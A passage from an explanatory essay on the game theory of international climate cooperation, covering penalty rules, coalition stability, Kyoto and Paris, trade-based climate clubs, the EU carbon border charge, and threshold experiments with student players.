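Suppose the factor is 2 and one of the ten states cuts 1.5 gigatons instead of 2. Its shortfall is 0.5 and the average shortfall is 0.05, so it owes 2.9 gigatons in the next round and each of the others owes 1.9. The total is still 20 gigatons, the best amount for all ten, so no new deal could make everybody better off. The other nine save money by cutting less, so they have no reason to forgive the shortfall. Mason, Polasky and Tarui had already proposed keeping the total constant, with harsher punishments. Their *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation* (2016) simulates a self-enforcing treaty that achieves the efficient policy.

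If the offender keeps refusing to comply, the penalty grows. Under the formula, a state that never cuts anything owes 5.6 gigatons in the second round and about 12 in the third. By the fourth, the other nine are supposed to emit more than they would have with no climate policy. The proof depends on this escalation having no limit, so that refusing forever becomes infinitely bad. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that if there is a limit to how much states can emit or lose, the result depends on costs and on how patient the states are. They also assume that the states have already agreed on their targets and trade emission permits on an efficient market. Their rule seems better suited to small lapses among states that want the treaty to last than to a government that wants to leave it.

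Battaglini and Harstad argue in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2012; journal version 2016) that short treaties discourage investment in clean energy. A country that has built many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tougher target at the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest too little before each round of talks, which economists call the hold-up problem. A long treaty avoids it. But if one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short treaty in the hope that it will soon return. They then invest little, and the higher emissions harm the absent country too.

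The number of members this threat can hold together depends heavily on costs. Suppose states value the next period at 90 percent of the present one. By Harstad's formulas, the largest stable treaty has 21 members if the cost of adding clean energy rises as steeply as the loss from using less energy, and only 4 if it rises twice as steeply. A large coalition also depends on a treaty that binds its members on emissions for its whole term but leaves their investments out. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the timing of investment so that short treaties caused no hold-up, the coalition was small again.

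Minimum participation rules are simpler. Many environmental treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. If the ten-state treaty needed all ten, a state that refused would get $38 billion instead of $200 billion, so each would sign. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows why states that would like to free ride may still agree to such a rule, although in its model only some of the states join.

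The rule works only if states would abandon the treaty when one signature is missing. Nine willing states could get $166 billion each by going ahead without the tenth, but only $38 billion each by keeping to the rule. The tenth state would get $326 billion if they went ahead, so it has a strong incentive to wait and see whether they give in. The rule also doesn't stop a state from leaving after the treaty takes effect.

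Farsighted states consider how the other members will respond if they leave a coalition. In Harstad's account of this approach, a state that leaves can't come back. A coalition of four is unstable, since one member can leave and count on the other three to stay. In a coalition of five, a member can foresee that if it leaves, the remaining four will shrink to three. It would then get $62 billion as an outsider, less than the $70 billion it gets as a member, so it stays. By the same reasoning, the next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. With ten states and a coalition of eight, total cuts would be 13.2 gigatons, two thirds of the best amount.

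Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, modelled a world economy with farsighted states and found that several coalitions, some of them large, can coexist. They call it unrealistic to assume, as Barrett did, that a country leaving a coalition ignores how others will react. The historical evidence only partly supports their view. Japan refused a new Kyoto target partly because the United States and China had none, which looks like a coalition shrinking. But no other country left the Paris Agreement when the United States did in 2020. A government considering leaving today has more reason to expect the others to stay.

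In Karp and Sakamoto's own model, any member's departure dissolves the whole treaty and starts a new negotiation with an unpredictable outcome. Members soon abandon a weak treaty in the hope of a better one, but they keep a strong treaty unless they think they could easily get another. Patient states can therefore reach a large and lasting treaty after several failures. This result depends on one departure ending the treaty for everybody, which neither Kyoto nor Paris provides for, so the model offers less comfort about the record since 1992 than it first appears to.

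### Reading Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol committed 37 countries to targets, many more than the basic model allows. Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements since 1800, including amendments and protocols, and note that members usually comply even without explicit sanctions. Economists call this contrast with their theory the paradox of international agreements. Part of the explanation is surely that many treaties require little, so compliance doesn't show that their members have overcome the temptation to free ride.

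Kyoto demanded much more of some members than of others. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the treaty could not meet the 55 percent condition without Russia. The minimum participation rule did bring in Russia, which had been reluctant, but Russia could meet its target without any effort. It only had to keep its emissions from exceeding their 1990 level, and they had fallen about a third below that when Soviet industry collapsed.

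Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that fell short had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. Heitzig and colleagues object that this extra cut comes on top of what everybody else already owes, so the total rises above the best amount and all the parties have a reason to relax it. They also point out that a country that never makes up its shortfall goes unpunished. In practice, a country could also decline a target for the next period or withdraw altogether. Nordhaus blames free riding for Kyoto's failure. The treaty's design left room for free riding, but the theory treats each state as a single decision maker, so it can't explain whether the American refusal to ratify came from a calculation of national interest or from domestic political conflict.

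The Paris Agreement gave up depth to gain members. Harstad measures a treaty's depth by a weight, w, which is how much each member counts the other members' gains when it decides how much to cut. A member ignores those gains at w = 0 and counts them as fully as its own at w = 1, as in Barrett's coalition. The largest stable treaty has 1 + 2/w members, so a treaty with full weight has three and a more modest one, with a lower w, can have many. Finus and Maus had summed up this result in the title of their 2008 paper, "Modesty May Pay!"

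A modest treaty does fairly well in the ten-state example. If w is 2/9, all ten states join and each cuts 0.6 gigatons, the same as each member of the three-state treaty would cut. The total is 6 gigatons instead of 3.2, and the states get 51 percent of the possible gain instead of 29 percent. For any number of equal states, the formula implies that under the deepest treaty all of them would join, each state cuts three times what it would cut alone. That is 30 percent of the best cut for ten states, but only 1.5 percent for 200. In the real world, however, a few large economies dominate, and Nordhaus's index of 12 percent corresponds to about eight equal states.

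Harstad argues that a state setting its own target pledges a little more than it would do anyway, to reduce the risk that others will refuse to ratify or comply because its pledge is too weak. He also explains why governments changed course between 1997 and 2015. A broad, shallow treaty is the better choice when many important states might join but few are committed to joining regardless of its terms. By 2015, several developing countries had become large emitters, and some of Kyoto's original members no longer wanted a Kyoto-style treaty.

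This account fits the facts, but Kyoto and Paris are only two data points, as Harstad says, and a treaty with w equal to zero would also attract nearly everyone. Rogelj noted that some countries are on track only because they set weak targets, and for them w is probably close to zero. The pledges of the EU and a few others are harder to dismiss this way.

Harstad's work on the length of treaties shows the trade-off in renewing Paris Agreement pledges every five years. Short periods let governments adjust to new science and cheaper technology, but they bring back the hold-up problem, since a country that invests heavily now may face demands for more later. Letting each country write its own pledge reduces this problem. But each new pledge is also supposed to go beyond the last, which gives a cautious government a reason to make a modest first pledge.

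Like Kyoto, Paris had a minimum participation rule, which required 55 countries with 55 percent of world emissions to join before the agreement took effect. Paris met that threshold within a year, partly because joining didn't commit any country to a particular cut. The rule didn't apply after that, so when the United States left, the agreement stayed in force for everyone else, and Americans kept benefiting from the remaining members' cuts. By contrast, a serious breach of the fur seal treaty could have ended the arrangement for all four countries, including the one that had broken it.

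## Trade penalties as a way to make cooperation pay

Countries cannot stop another country from benefiting from a milder climate, but they can charge it for selling in their markets. Members of a climate club share a minimum carbon price and put tariffs on imports from non-members. A state deciding whether to join weighs the cost of the higher carbon price against its losses from the tariffs.

### When a tariff is high enough

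In the ten-state example, each state acting alone sets a carbon price of $20 a ton and cuts 0.2 gigatons a year. Suppose a club requires a price of $50. A state that joins cuts 0.5 gigatons, which costs it an extra $10.5 billion and brings it an extra $6 billion in climate benefits, so it loses $4.5 billion. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider $5 billion a year, a single member is enough to make another state join, because staying out costs more than joining.

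| Club's carbon price | Net loss to a state that adopts it | Members needed to make joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4.5 billion | 1 |
| $100 | $32 billion | 7 |
| $200 | $162 billion | 33 |

The club can't reach $200, the best price for the world, because a holdout faces tariffs from at most nine members, which can enforce a price of about $115. Doubling the losses from tariffs raises this only to about $154, because the loss from joining grows with the square of the gap between the club's price and the state's own price. The number of founders also matters, because at $100 no other state has a reason to join until the club has seven members.

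Unlike a threat to stop cutting emissions, a tariff doesn't have to hurt the states that impose it. A large economy can even gain from one, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. The sellers then bear part of the tariff, while the importing government collects all of it. But this works only if the tariff is small and the other side doesn't retaliate with tariffs.

### Nordhaus's fifteen regions

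Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of the 2011 world economy, divided into 15 regions. He tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent, and let regions join or leave until no group of them would gain by switching. His tariff applies to everything an outsider sells to members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making it. A tariff based on carbon content would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal plants.

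In one of his examples, the United States considers joining a club of high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. Without tariffs, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. Only $15.6 billion of that difference comes from avoiding other members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from charging tariffs to countries still outside, and this gain disappears once everyone has joined. The club can survive without it, but narrowly. If all the other regions were members, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion under a 2 percent tariff.

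| Carbon price (2011 dollars) | Cut in emissions if all join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions, with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All regions, with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Most regions, with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Never all regions, even with a 10% tariff |

With no tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with a coalition of the industrial countries that had Kyoto targets, but without penalties, the coalition collapsed in every run. With tariffs, Canada joined in 88 percent of the cases and the EU in 83 percent, but India joined in only 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. South Africa's economy uses so much coal that joining and staying out are both expensive for it.

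The $100 club fails for the same reason as the $200 club in the ten-state example. The cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price, but the tariff does no more harm than before. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so few regions joined. Fifty dollars in 2011 is a little over $70 today, far below the EPA's estimate of about $240 for the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus therefore showed that small tariffs could support a moderate carbon price, which would be a large improvement on the present but well short of the best policy.

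### Why border carbon charges do so little

A border carbon charge is milder than a club's tariff. It taxes imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, usually at the carbon price domestic producers pay. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) calculated the most such charges could achieve. They modeled 18 industries in 19 countries and regions, and assumed that a ton of carbon dioxide does $156 of damage worldwide. They used the environmental taxes each government already collects to infer how much of that damage it cares about.

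If every government sets the carbon tax that is best for its own country, world emissions fall by 5.4 percent. If each also adds the border taxes that are best for its country, emissions fall by 6.6 percent. The best worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41 percent. The border taxes therefore close only 3.4 percent of the gap between the domestic taxes and the best worldwide tax.

The modeled charge depends on an industry's average emissions in the exporting country. A Turkish steelmaker that installs a cleaner furnace barely changes the Turkish average, so it pays almost the same charge as before. The charge therefore gives it little reason to buy the furnace.

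Most emissions also come from goods and services that never cross a border, so other countries can't tax them at customs. Industries that trade little of what they produce account for more than 80 percent of the emissions from production. Transport alone, which includes services such as Jakarta's buses, accounts for over a quarter.

The remaining reason is that when border taxes reduce demand for coal, oil and gas, these fuels get cheaper and countries without a carbon tax burn more of them. In the model, Saudi Arabia's emissions rise by 4.8 percent when other governments tax carbon at home, and by 11.5 percent when they add border taxes.

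The EU's actual charge should do somewhat better on the first point, because it is based on a factory's own emissions where the exporter can document them. The EU also subtracts any carbon price already paid in the exporting country, which gives foreign governments a reason to introduce one. The 3.4 percent figure doesn't include that effect.

### The founders decide how far a club can go

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then used trade taxes as a threat. The founders of a club adopt a carbon price and trade freely with any country that does the same. They tax trade with all other countries at the rates that benefit members most, typically about 17 percent. Outsiders retaliate, a response Nordhaus had ruled out. For each set of founders, the table gives the highest carbon price at which every country ends up joining.

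| Founders | Carbon price | Cut in world emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The order in which countries join depends on their trade with existing members. When the EU and the United States are the founders, Canada, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea are among the first to join because they sell so much to the founders. Once they join, the remaining countries face heavier penalties. China joins late, and Australia and India join last, after which no country pays penalties.

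Trade penalties are at least ten times as effective when governments use them to change other governments' policies as when they use them to tax foreign carbon. A government can tax its own bus companies and power plants, which foreign customs offices cannot tax.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) examines how a few large economies could act without persuading everyone to adopt their carbon price. The United States and the EU set a price for themselves, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. Iverson sets the fraction at 43 percent, as high as he thinks it can go without starting a trade war. The scheme works like a donor's promise to match gifts to a charity. When the founders raise their own price by $10, everyone else has to raise theirs by $4.30, so the founders get more climate benefit for each dollar they spend. They choose a price equal to 60 percent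 of the global damage, about five and a half times what they would choose separately. World abatement rises from 7 percent of the efficient amount to 32 percent. If the two formed an ordinary club that nobody else joined, abatement would reach only 9 percent.

Iverson revised these figures after finding a calibration error, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. His result also depends on the founders disciplining each other. If one of them is too big to punish, abatement falls to 16 percent.

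Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, pays more attention to how countries differ in income, energy and exposure to warming. The best club in his model has a carbon tax of $110 and a 50 percent tariff, and it leaves out Russia and other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria. These countries earn a lot from fossil fuels, or trade too little with the club for the tariff to hurt them much. Raising the tariff further would not bring them in, because a country can't lose more than its gains from trade. If free riding were not a problem, the best tax would be $130 with every country included. Tariffs aimed at oil and gas exports would bring in the producers as well.

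In all these models, the club is new. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, would instead make a carbon price a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They estimate that dissolving the WTO would reduce consumption by about 4 percent on average, so members have a strong incentive to stay. Every country would then accept a price of $61, or up to $106 if a fund compensated those who lose most. But if members rejected the proposal, the WTO would end. This threat has the same weakness as a treaty that needs every signature, since after a rejection the members would all be better off keeping the WTO without a carbon price than dissolving it.

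### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success for trade penalties in an environmental treaty. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped exporting them to those countries too. The import ban later covered products containing CFCs as well. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

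The trade restrictions removed an obvious reward for staying out, since a country outside the treaty could otherwise have attracted CFC factories from members and sold the output back to them. But many governments had good reasons to act even without the restrictions. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. In the two-country game, this would be like a country spending $6 billion on a cut and gaining $390 billion from it.

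Protecting the ozone layer was therefore never a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Poorer countries expected to gain less, and in 1990 rich countries set up a fund to pay these countries' extra costs. China and India joined only after that. The treaty combined the threat of trade penalties with payments and a very profitable goal, so its success doesn't show how well the threat would have worked alone. An agreement to cut carbon dioxide would have to rely much more on that threat.

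### Europe's border carbon charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the largest current test of linking trade to carbon. Starting in October 2023, importers had to report emissions but not pay for them, and the mechanism took financial effect on 1 January 2026, according to S&P Global. It covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. Under the 2023 law that created it, the charge starts very low and reaches full strength in 2034, as European producers gradually lose their free emission permits.

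On 1 December 2026, negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to extend the EU's carbon border levy to 417 more products from 2028, most of them industrial goods made largely of steel and aluminum. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this will raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. That is about a tenth of EU imports, whereas Nordhaus's tariff covers all of them. Both sides must still formally adopt the deal. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that it also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances".

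A foreign government can collect part of the charge itself by pricing carbon at home. Suppose that making a ton of steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide and that the EU's carbon price is €80 per ton. At full strength, the charge on that steel is €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €40 per ton of carbon dioxide at home, the EU charges only €80. The steelmaker pays €160 in total either way, but in the second case its own government gets half.

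This incentive is real but small. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Carbon markets as a response to the EU CBAM* estimates that India would keep €676 million a year in revenue if its carbon price were half as high as the EU's. India emits about 4.5 gigatons a year, so the reward comes to about 15 euro cents per ton emitted. That may persuade India to price the carbon in exported steel, but it gives India almost no reason to close a coal plant that supplies Indian homes.

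Several governments have introduced or extended carbon prices since the EU announced its planned carbon border charge. Turkey is the clearest case. The EU is its largest export market, and IPC–Mercator's *Between Challenges and Opportunities* (2026) describes how concern about the charge led Turkey to ratify the Paris Agreement in 2021 and later adopt its first climate law. Turkey has since launched an emissions market. It is also among the first countries to join the climate club in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model. In Daily Sabah's *Europe wanted its carbon border tax to go global*, an analyst at the International Emissions Trading Association reports "a clear step change in the reaction" of the EU's trading partners over a year. Another source in the article says that Japan cited the charge in its case for carbon pricing.

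Elsewhere the link is weaker. Brazil passed a law creating an emissions market in December 2024, but its exports to the EU that are subject to the charge are worth only 0.1 percent of its GDP, according to DevelopmentAid's *Global reactions to the EU's carbon border adjustment*. Brazil seems unlikely to price carbon across much of its industry to protect so little trade. China opened its national market in 2021 with power plants, which export almost nothing to Europe. In 2025 it added steel, cement and aluminum, three of the sectors that the EU charges, and European influence is more plausible there. But Chinese permits cost only about a tenth as much as European ones that year, so a country can have a carbon market without a carbon price high enough to change much.

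### Opposition from trading partners

India and South Africa have also repeatedly objected that the EU imposed the charge without their agreement, according to Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that developing countries that were willing to accept the Antalya pact still complained about the adverse effects of such measures, among other things. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU. Countries at the conference also failed to agree on the forum that discusses how one country's climate policies affect other countries' economies.

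Governments that oppose the charge often adopt carbon prices themselves. Brazil, for example, calls the charge discriminatory while building its own carbon market. A government that dislikes paying the EU has good reason to complain in public and collect the money itself, so protests at a climate conference are poor evidence that a penalty isn't working.

Trade penalties may still lead to retaliation, which can destroy a club. When the EU began charging foreign airlines for their emissions in 2012, China held up orders for Airbus planes and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to pay. Within a year, the EU had suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. E3G's *Safeguarding the EU's CBAM to strengthen global partnerships* credits the EU with calming India in the current dispute by offering, during trade talks, to cooperate on carbon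 pricing. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026), published just before COP31, suggests the calm may not last.

The models differ on how much retaliation matters. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, clubs hold together despite retaliation. In Bourany's, retaliation makes a small club less stable but can strengthen a large one, because a trade war with most of the world economy would hurt outsiders more. The EU alone is in the weaker position of a small club, and it has already promised the United States more flexibility in how it applies its carbon border charge.

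Trade law makes effective penalties hard to impose. The EU designed its carbon border charge to treat foreign and European producers alike, which is its best defense under WTO rules. Russia challenged the charge in 2025, and EcoPolitic's *CBAM* describes the central question as whether it protects the environment or discriminates against foreign goods. But a charge that only treats producers alike is a weak penalty. Making a dollar's worth of goods emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide on average, so a price of $110 a ton adds only about 3 percent to the cost of imports. Bourany calculates that a carbon-based tariff would need a price of about $1,250 a ton to put as much pressure on outsiders as his 50 percent tariff, and a price that high would not be equal treatment. Nordhaus accepted that his uniform tariff would conflict with existing treaties and wanted governments to amend them,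 which would require the consent of many of the countries the tariff is meant to punish.

The charge may also be unfair to poorer exporters, who did little to cause warming and often can't borrow cheaply to build cleaner factories. Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income level. Exempting the poorest would weaken a club only slightly, since they emit little, but exempting India would leave out 8 percent of world emissions. Iverson's lower price for the second tier partly answers the objection. He acknowledges that critics may call his scheme "neocolonial bullying" and replies that cooperation needs coercion from somewhere, and that the second tier would gain the most from it. That may be true on average, but it won't satisfy a country that had no say in the rules.

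### Why nobody has founded a club

The G7 countries set up the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price and no penalties. The three possible founders in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's table are the United States, China and the EU. The United States is leaving the climate convention. Two Republican senators, Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham, reintroduced a bill in 2025 to charge imports for their pollution, but it would not put a carbon price on American producers. China's carbon price is too low for it to lead a club at $89. The EU has the price and the border charge, but its resolve is weakening. *EU loosens carbon market rules to let industry pollute for longer* (Makuch, 2026) reports on a July proposal that would let steelmakers and power generators keep emitting well into the 2040s.

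This reluctance is a problem for the free-riding diagnosis as well as the remedy. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate that leading a club would raise the EU's welfare by 0.7 percent, while acting alone would raise it by less than 0.4 percent at best. If the model is roughly right and states simply pursue their national interest, the EU should have founded a club already. The model may overstate the gains, since it omits factors such as Europe's military dependence on the United States. Another likely reason the EU hasn't founded a club is that carbon prices have powerful domestic opponents, who are missing from a model that treats each state as a single actor.

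If a tariff leads a government to adopt a carbon price, this does not show that free riding had held that government back, because a large enough tariff can work whatever the obstacle was. A government that had relied on other countries' emissions cuts and one that had given in to its steelmakers could respond in the same way. In Turkey, the charge gave exporters a reason to want a domestic carbon price, so it may have worked by changing the balance of interests inside the country.

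Looking at which emissions governments choose to price would be more informative. A government that wants only to avoid the EU's charge will price the carbon in exported steel and aluminum, but not the emissions from its power plants and cars. If a government also sets a high carbon price on the electricity its citizens use, which the EU does not reward, it must have a reason other than avoiding the penalty.

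## Whether climate change is a prisoner's dilemma: thresholds and laboratory games

Governments need the threat of tariffs only if they would otherwise gain by not cutting emissions. In the two-country game they would, because a cut costs $6 billion and is worth only $4 billion to the country that makes it. But that game assumes that every cut does the same amount of good. Some parts of the climate, such as ice sheets and ocean currents, may have thresholds, levels of warming beyond which they change abruptly or irreversibly. A cut that kept the world below a threshold could be worth more than $6 billion to the country that made it, and the game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

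### How many cuts it takes

Suppose the two-country game also includes a catastrophe that would cost each country $10 billion, and that the countries can prevent it only if both cut emissions. The table gives each country's gain in billions of dollars compared with neither cutting, with A's gain first.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 12, 12 | −2, 4 |
| A does not cut | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

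If B cuts, A gets 12 by cutting too (the 2 from the original game plus the 10 it no longer loses) and 4 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A can't prevent the catastrophe and loses 2 by cutting. So each country does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, although each could catch a hare alone.

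A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries cut and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the first. Neither gains by breaking an agreement to cut if the other keeps it, so they need trust more than penalties. With these numbers, A should cut if it thinks B is at least 20 percent likely to do the same. If the catastrophe cost only $3 billion, that threshold would rise to two-thirds.

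Now suppose that one cut is enough to prevent the $10 billion catastrophe.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 12, 12 | 8, 14 |
| A does not cut | 14, 8 | 0, 0 |

If B does not cut, A gains 8 by cutting. If B does cut, A gets 14 by not cutting and 12 by cutting. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. In each of its Nash equilibria, one country cuts and the other free-rides, so each tries to convince the other that it will never cut.

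If even two cuts can't prevent the catastrophe, both countries lose $10 billion whatever they do, and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. The threat of a terrible catastrophe will therefore make a country cut only if the country believes its own cut could be what prevents it.

Beliefs about costs can change the game too. Suppose a cut costs $6 billion when one country makes it alone, but $3 billion each when both do, because bigger factories make cheaper batteries. Each country then gains $5 billion if both cut and $4 billion if it free rides, so the game is a stag hunt even without a catastrophe to avoid. Research on making steel without coal may be closer to a game of chicken. One country's breakthrough could serve everyone, so each would prefer that another country paid for it, but a large steelmaking country might pay if no other country did.

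These differences affect whether a country should cut emissions first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that cuts first loses money and doesn't change what the other does. In a stag hunt, once one country cuts, the other does best to cut too, whereas in chicken the other does best not to.

### Twenty-five possible games

DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, examined all 144 distinct games in which two countries each choose whether to cut emissions or pollute, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst without ties. DeCanio and Fremstad kept the 25 games in which both countries prefer cutting together to polluting together and each is better off when the other cuts.

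| Kind of game | Number | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 8 | Both cut |
| Prisoner's dilemma and close relatives | 3 | Neither cuts |
| Stag hunt | 1 | Both cut or neither does |
| Chicken and close relatives | 5 | One cuts, unless both play safe |
| "Unhappy" games | 6 | One cuts, even if both play safe |
| Cycles | 2 | No stable result |

A country that plays safe chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. In the chicken table, a country gets at least 8 if it cuts but could get 0 if it doesn't, so two countries that play safe would both cut. Either could then gain 2 by not cutting while the other still cuts.

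DeCanio and Fremstad rule out the no-conflict games because they think two decades of negotiation would have achieved more if agreement were that easy. They consider the prisoner's dilemma plausible because energy is central to economic and military power, and a great power may fear falling behind a rival more than warming. But they think the stag hunt fits the science better, because a government that sees climate change as a threat to civilization should prefer joint cuts to every other outcome, including free riding. If so, the main obstacle may be that leaders don't grasp the danger. They also take seriously some of the unhappy games, in which rich countries would cut emissions and poor ones would put growth first, regardless of what the other side did.

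The slow progress since 1992 doesn't show whether climate change is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because both games can end with neither side cutting emissions. DeCanio and Fremstad stress how severe the danger is, but a stag hunt also requires that one side's emissions be enough to cause it. They address this by pointing out that China and the United States are each large enough to disrupt the climate alone. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly argues that a large emitter would want to cut emissions if it were confident that enough others would.

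That works if China must choose between cutting and not cutting. In practice it can cut slightly less than it promised, and this will cause a catastrophe only if the world is already very close to the threshold. *Modeling International Climate Change Negotiations More Responsibly*, a reply to DeCanio and Fremstad, asks whether such simplified games can give reliable policy advice. These games are good at showing which beliefs matter, but they can't show which are true, or what happens when countries can cut emissions by any amount.

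### Six players and a target

If everyone knows where the threshold is, and avoiding it is well worth the cost, a treaty may not need penalties. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because a country that cut less than its share would bring the disaster on itself.

In 2008 the German biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment that tests this idea. Six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all faced a probability of losing it, which they knew from the start. They could see one another's payments but could not talk. A player who paid €2 every round in a successful group kept €20.

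In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues adapted the game for 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany. A computer decided the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal versions, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the unequal versions, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the others, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40 each. In half the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

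| Version | Chance of losing everything after failure | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski's game | 90% | 5 of 10 |
| Milinski's game | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Milinski's game | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| Tavoni, equal players | 50% | 5 of 10 |
| Tavoni, equal players with pledges | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| Tavoni, unequal players | 50% | 2 of 10 |
| Tavoni, unequal players with pledges | 50% | 6 of 10 |

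The groups facing a 10 percent risk were right, financially, not to reach the target. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 if the group succeeded. At 50 percent risk, both strategies paid an average of €20. Only the groups facing a 90 percent risk had a strong financial reason to cooperate, because each player could expect to keep just €4 if nobody contributed, yet half of those groups still failed.

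The large differences in Tavoni's table come from only ten groups per version. By a standard test, a gap as large as that between five and two successes would arise by chance about one time in three. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without, a difference that chance would produce about one time in nine. The players' behavior and opinions are more informative. In the first free round, the richer players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poorer players but only 62 percent of the richer ones agreed that the rich should pay more.

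Richer players don't always step in. In two later experiments with players of unequal wealth, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, the poorer players bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

Milinski later returned to the 90 percent version with Innocenti in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, using a much larger sample of 540 students in Nottingham, in 90 groups of six. They tested whether early disasters would make people try harder. In some groups, every player lost £1 each time the group fell behind schedule. In others, the loss rose from £1 to £16. A group that kept to the schedule lost nothing and paid no more in total. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups facing small losses and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses avoided them all, and neither kind reached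 the final target more often than groups without early losses.

Most groups succeeded, but the players did not share the cost equally. About 35 percent paid less than the equal share of £20, and others usually made up the difference. Milinski and Innocenti call the low payers extortioners, because the rest had to cover for them or probably lose everything. The game began as a stag hunt but took on the logic of chicken. Even a known threshold doesn't stop free riding if the free riders can count on others to rescue the group.

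The finding that groups with more extortioners failed more often is weaker than it sounds. Six players who each pay at least £20 always reach £120, so every group that failed must have included someone who paid less. The label also covers both a player who paid £18 and one who paid nothing.

### A threshold that nobody can find

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. The 400 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy ten poker chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player, like a small gain from slower warming. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

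In two versions, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other two, a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. In one of the fixed-threshold versions and one of the random-threshold versions, the wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

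| What players knew in advance | Average target proposed | Chips pledged by the group | Chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

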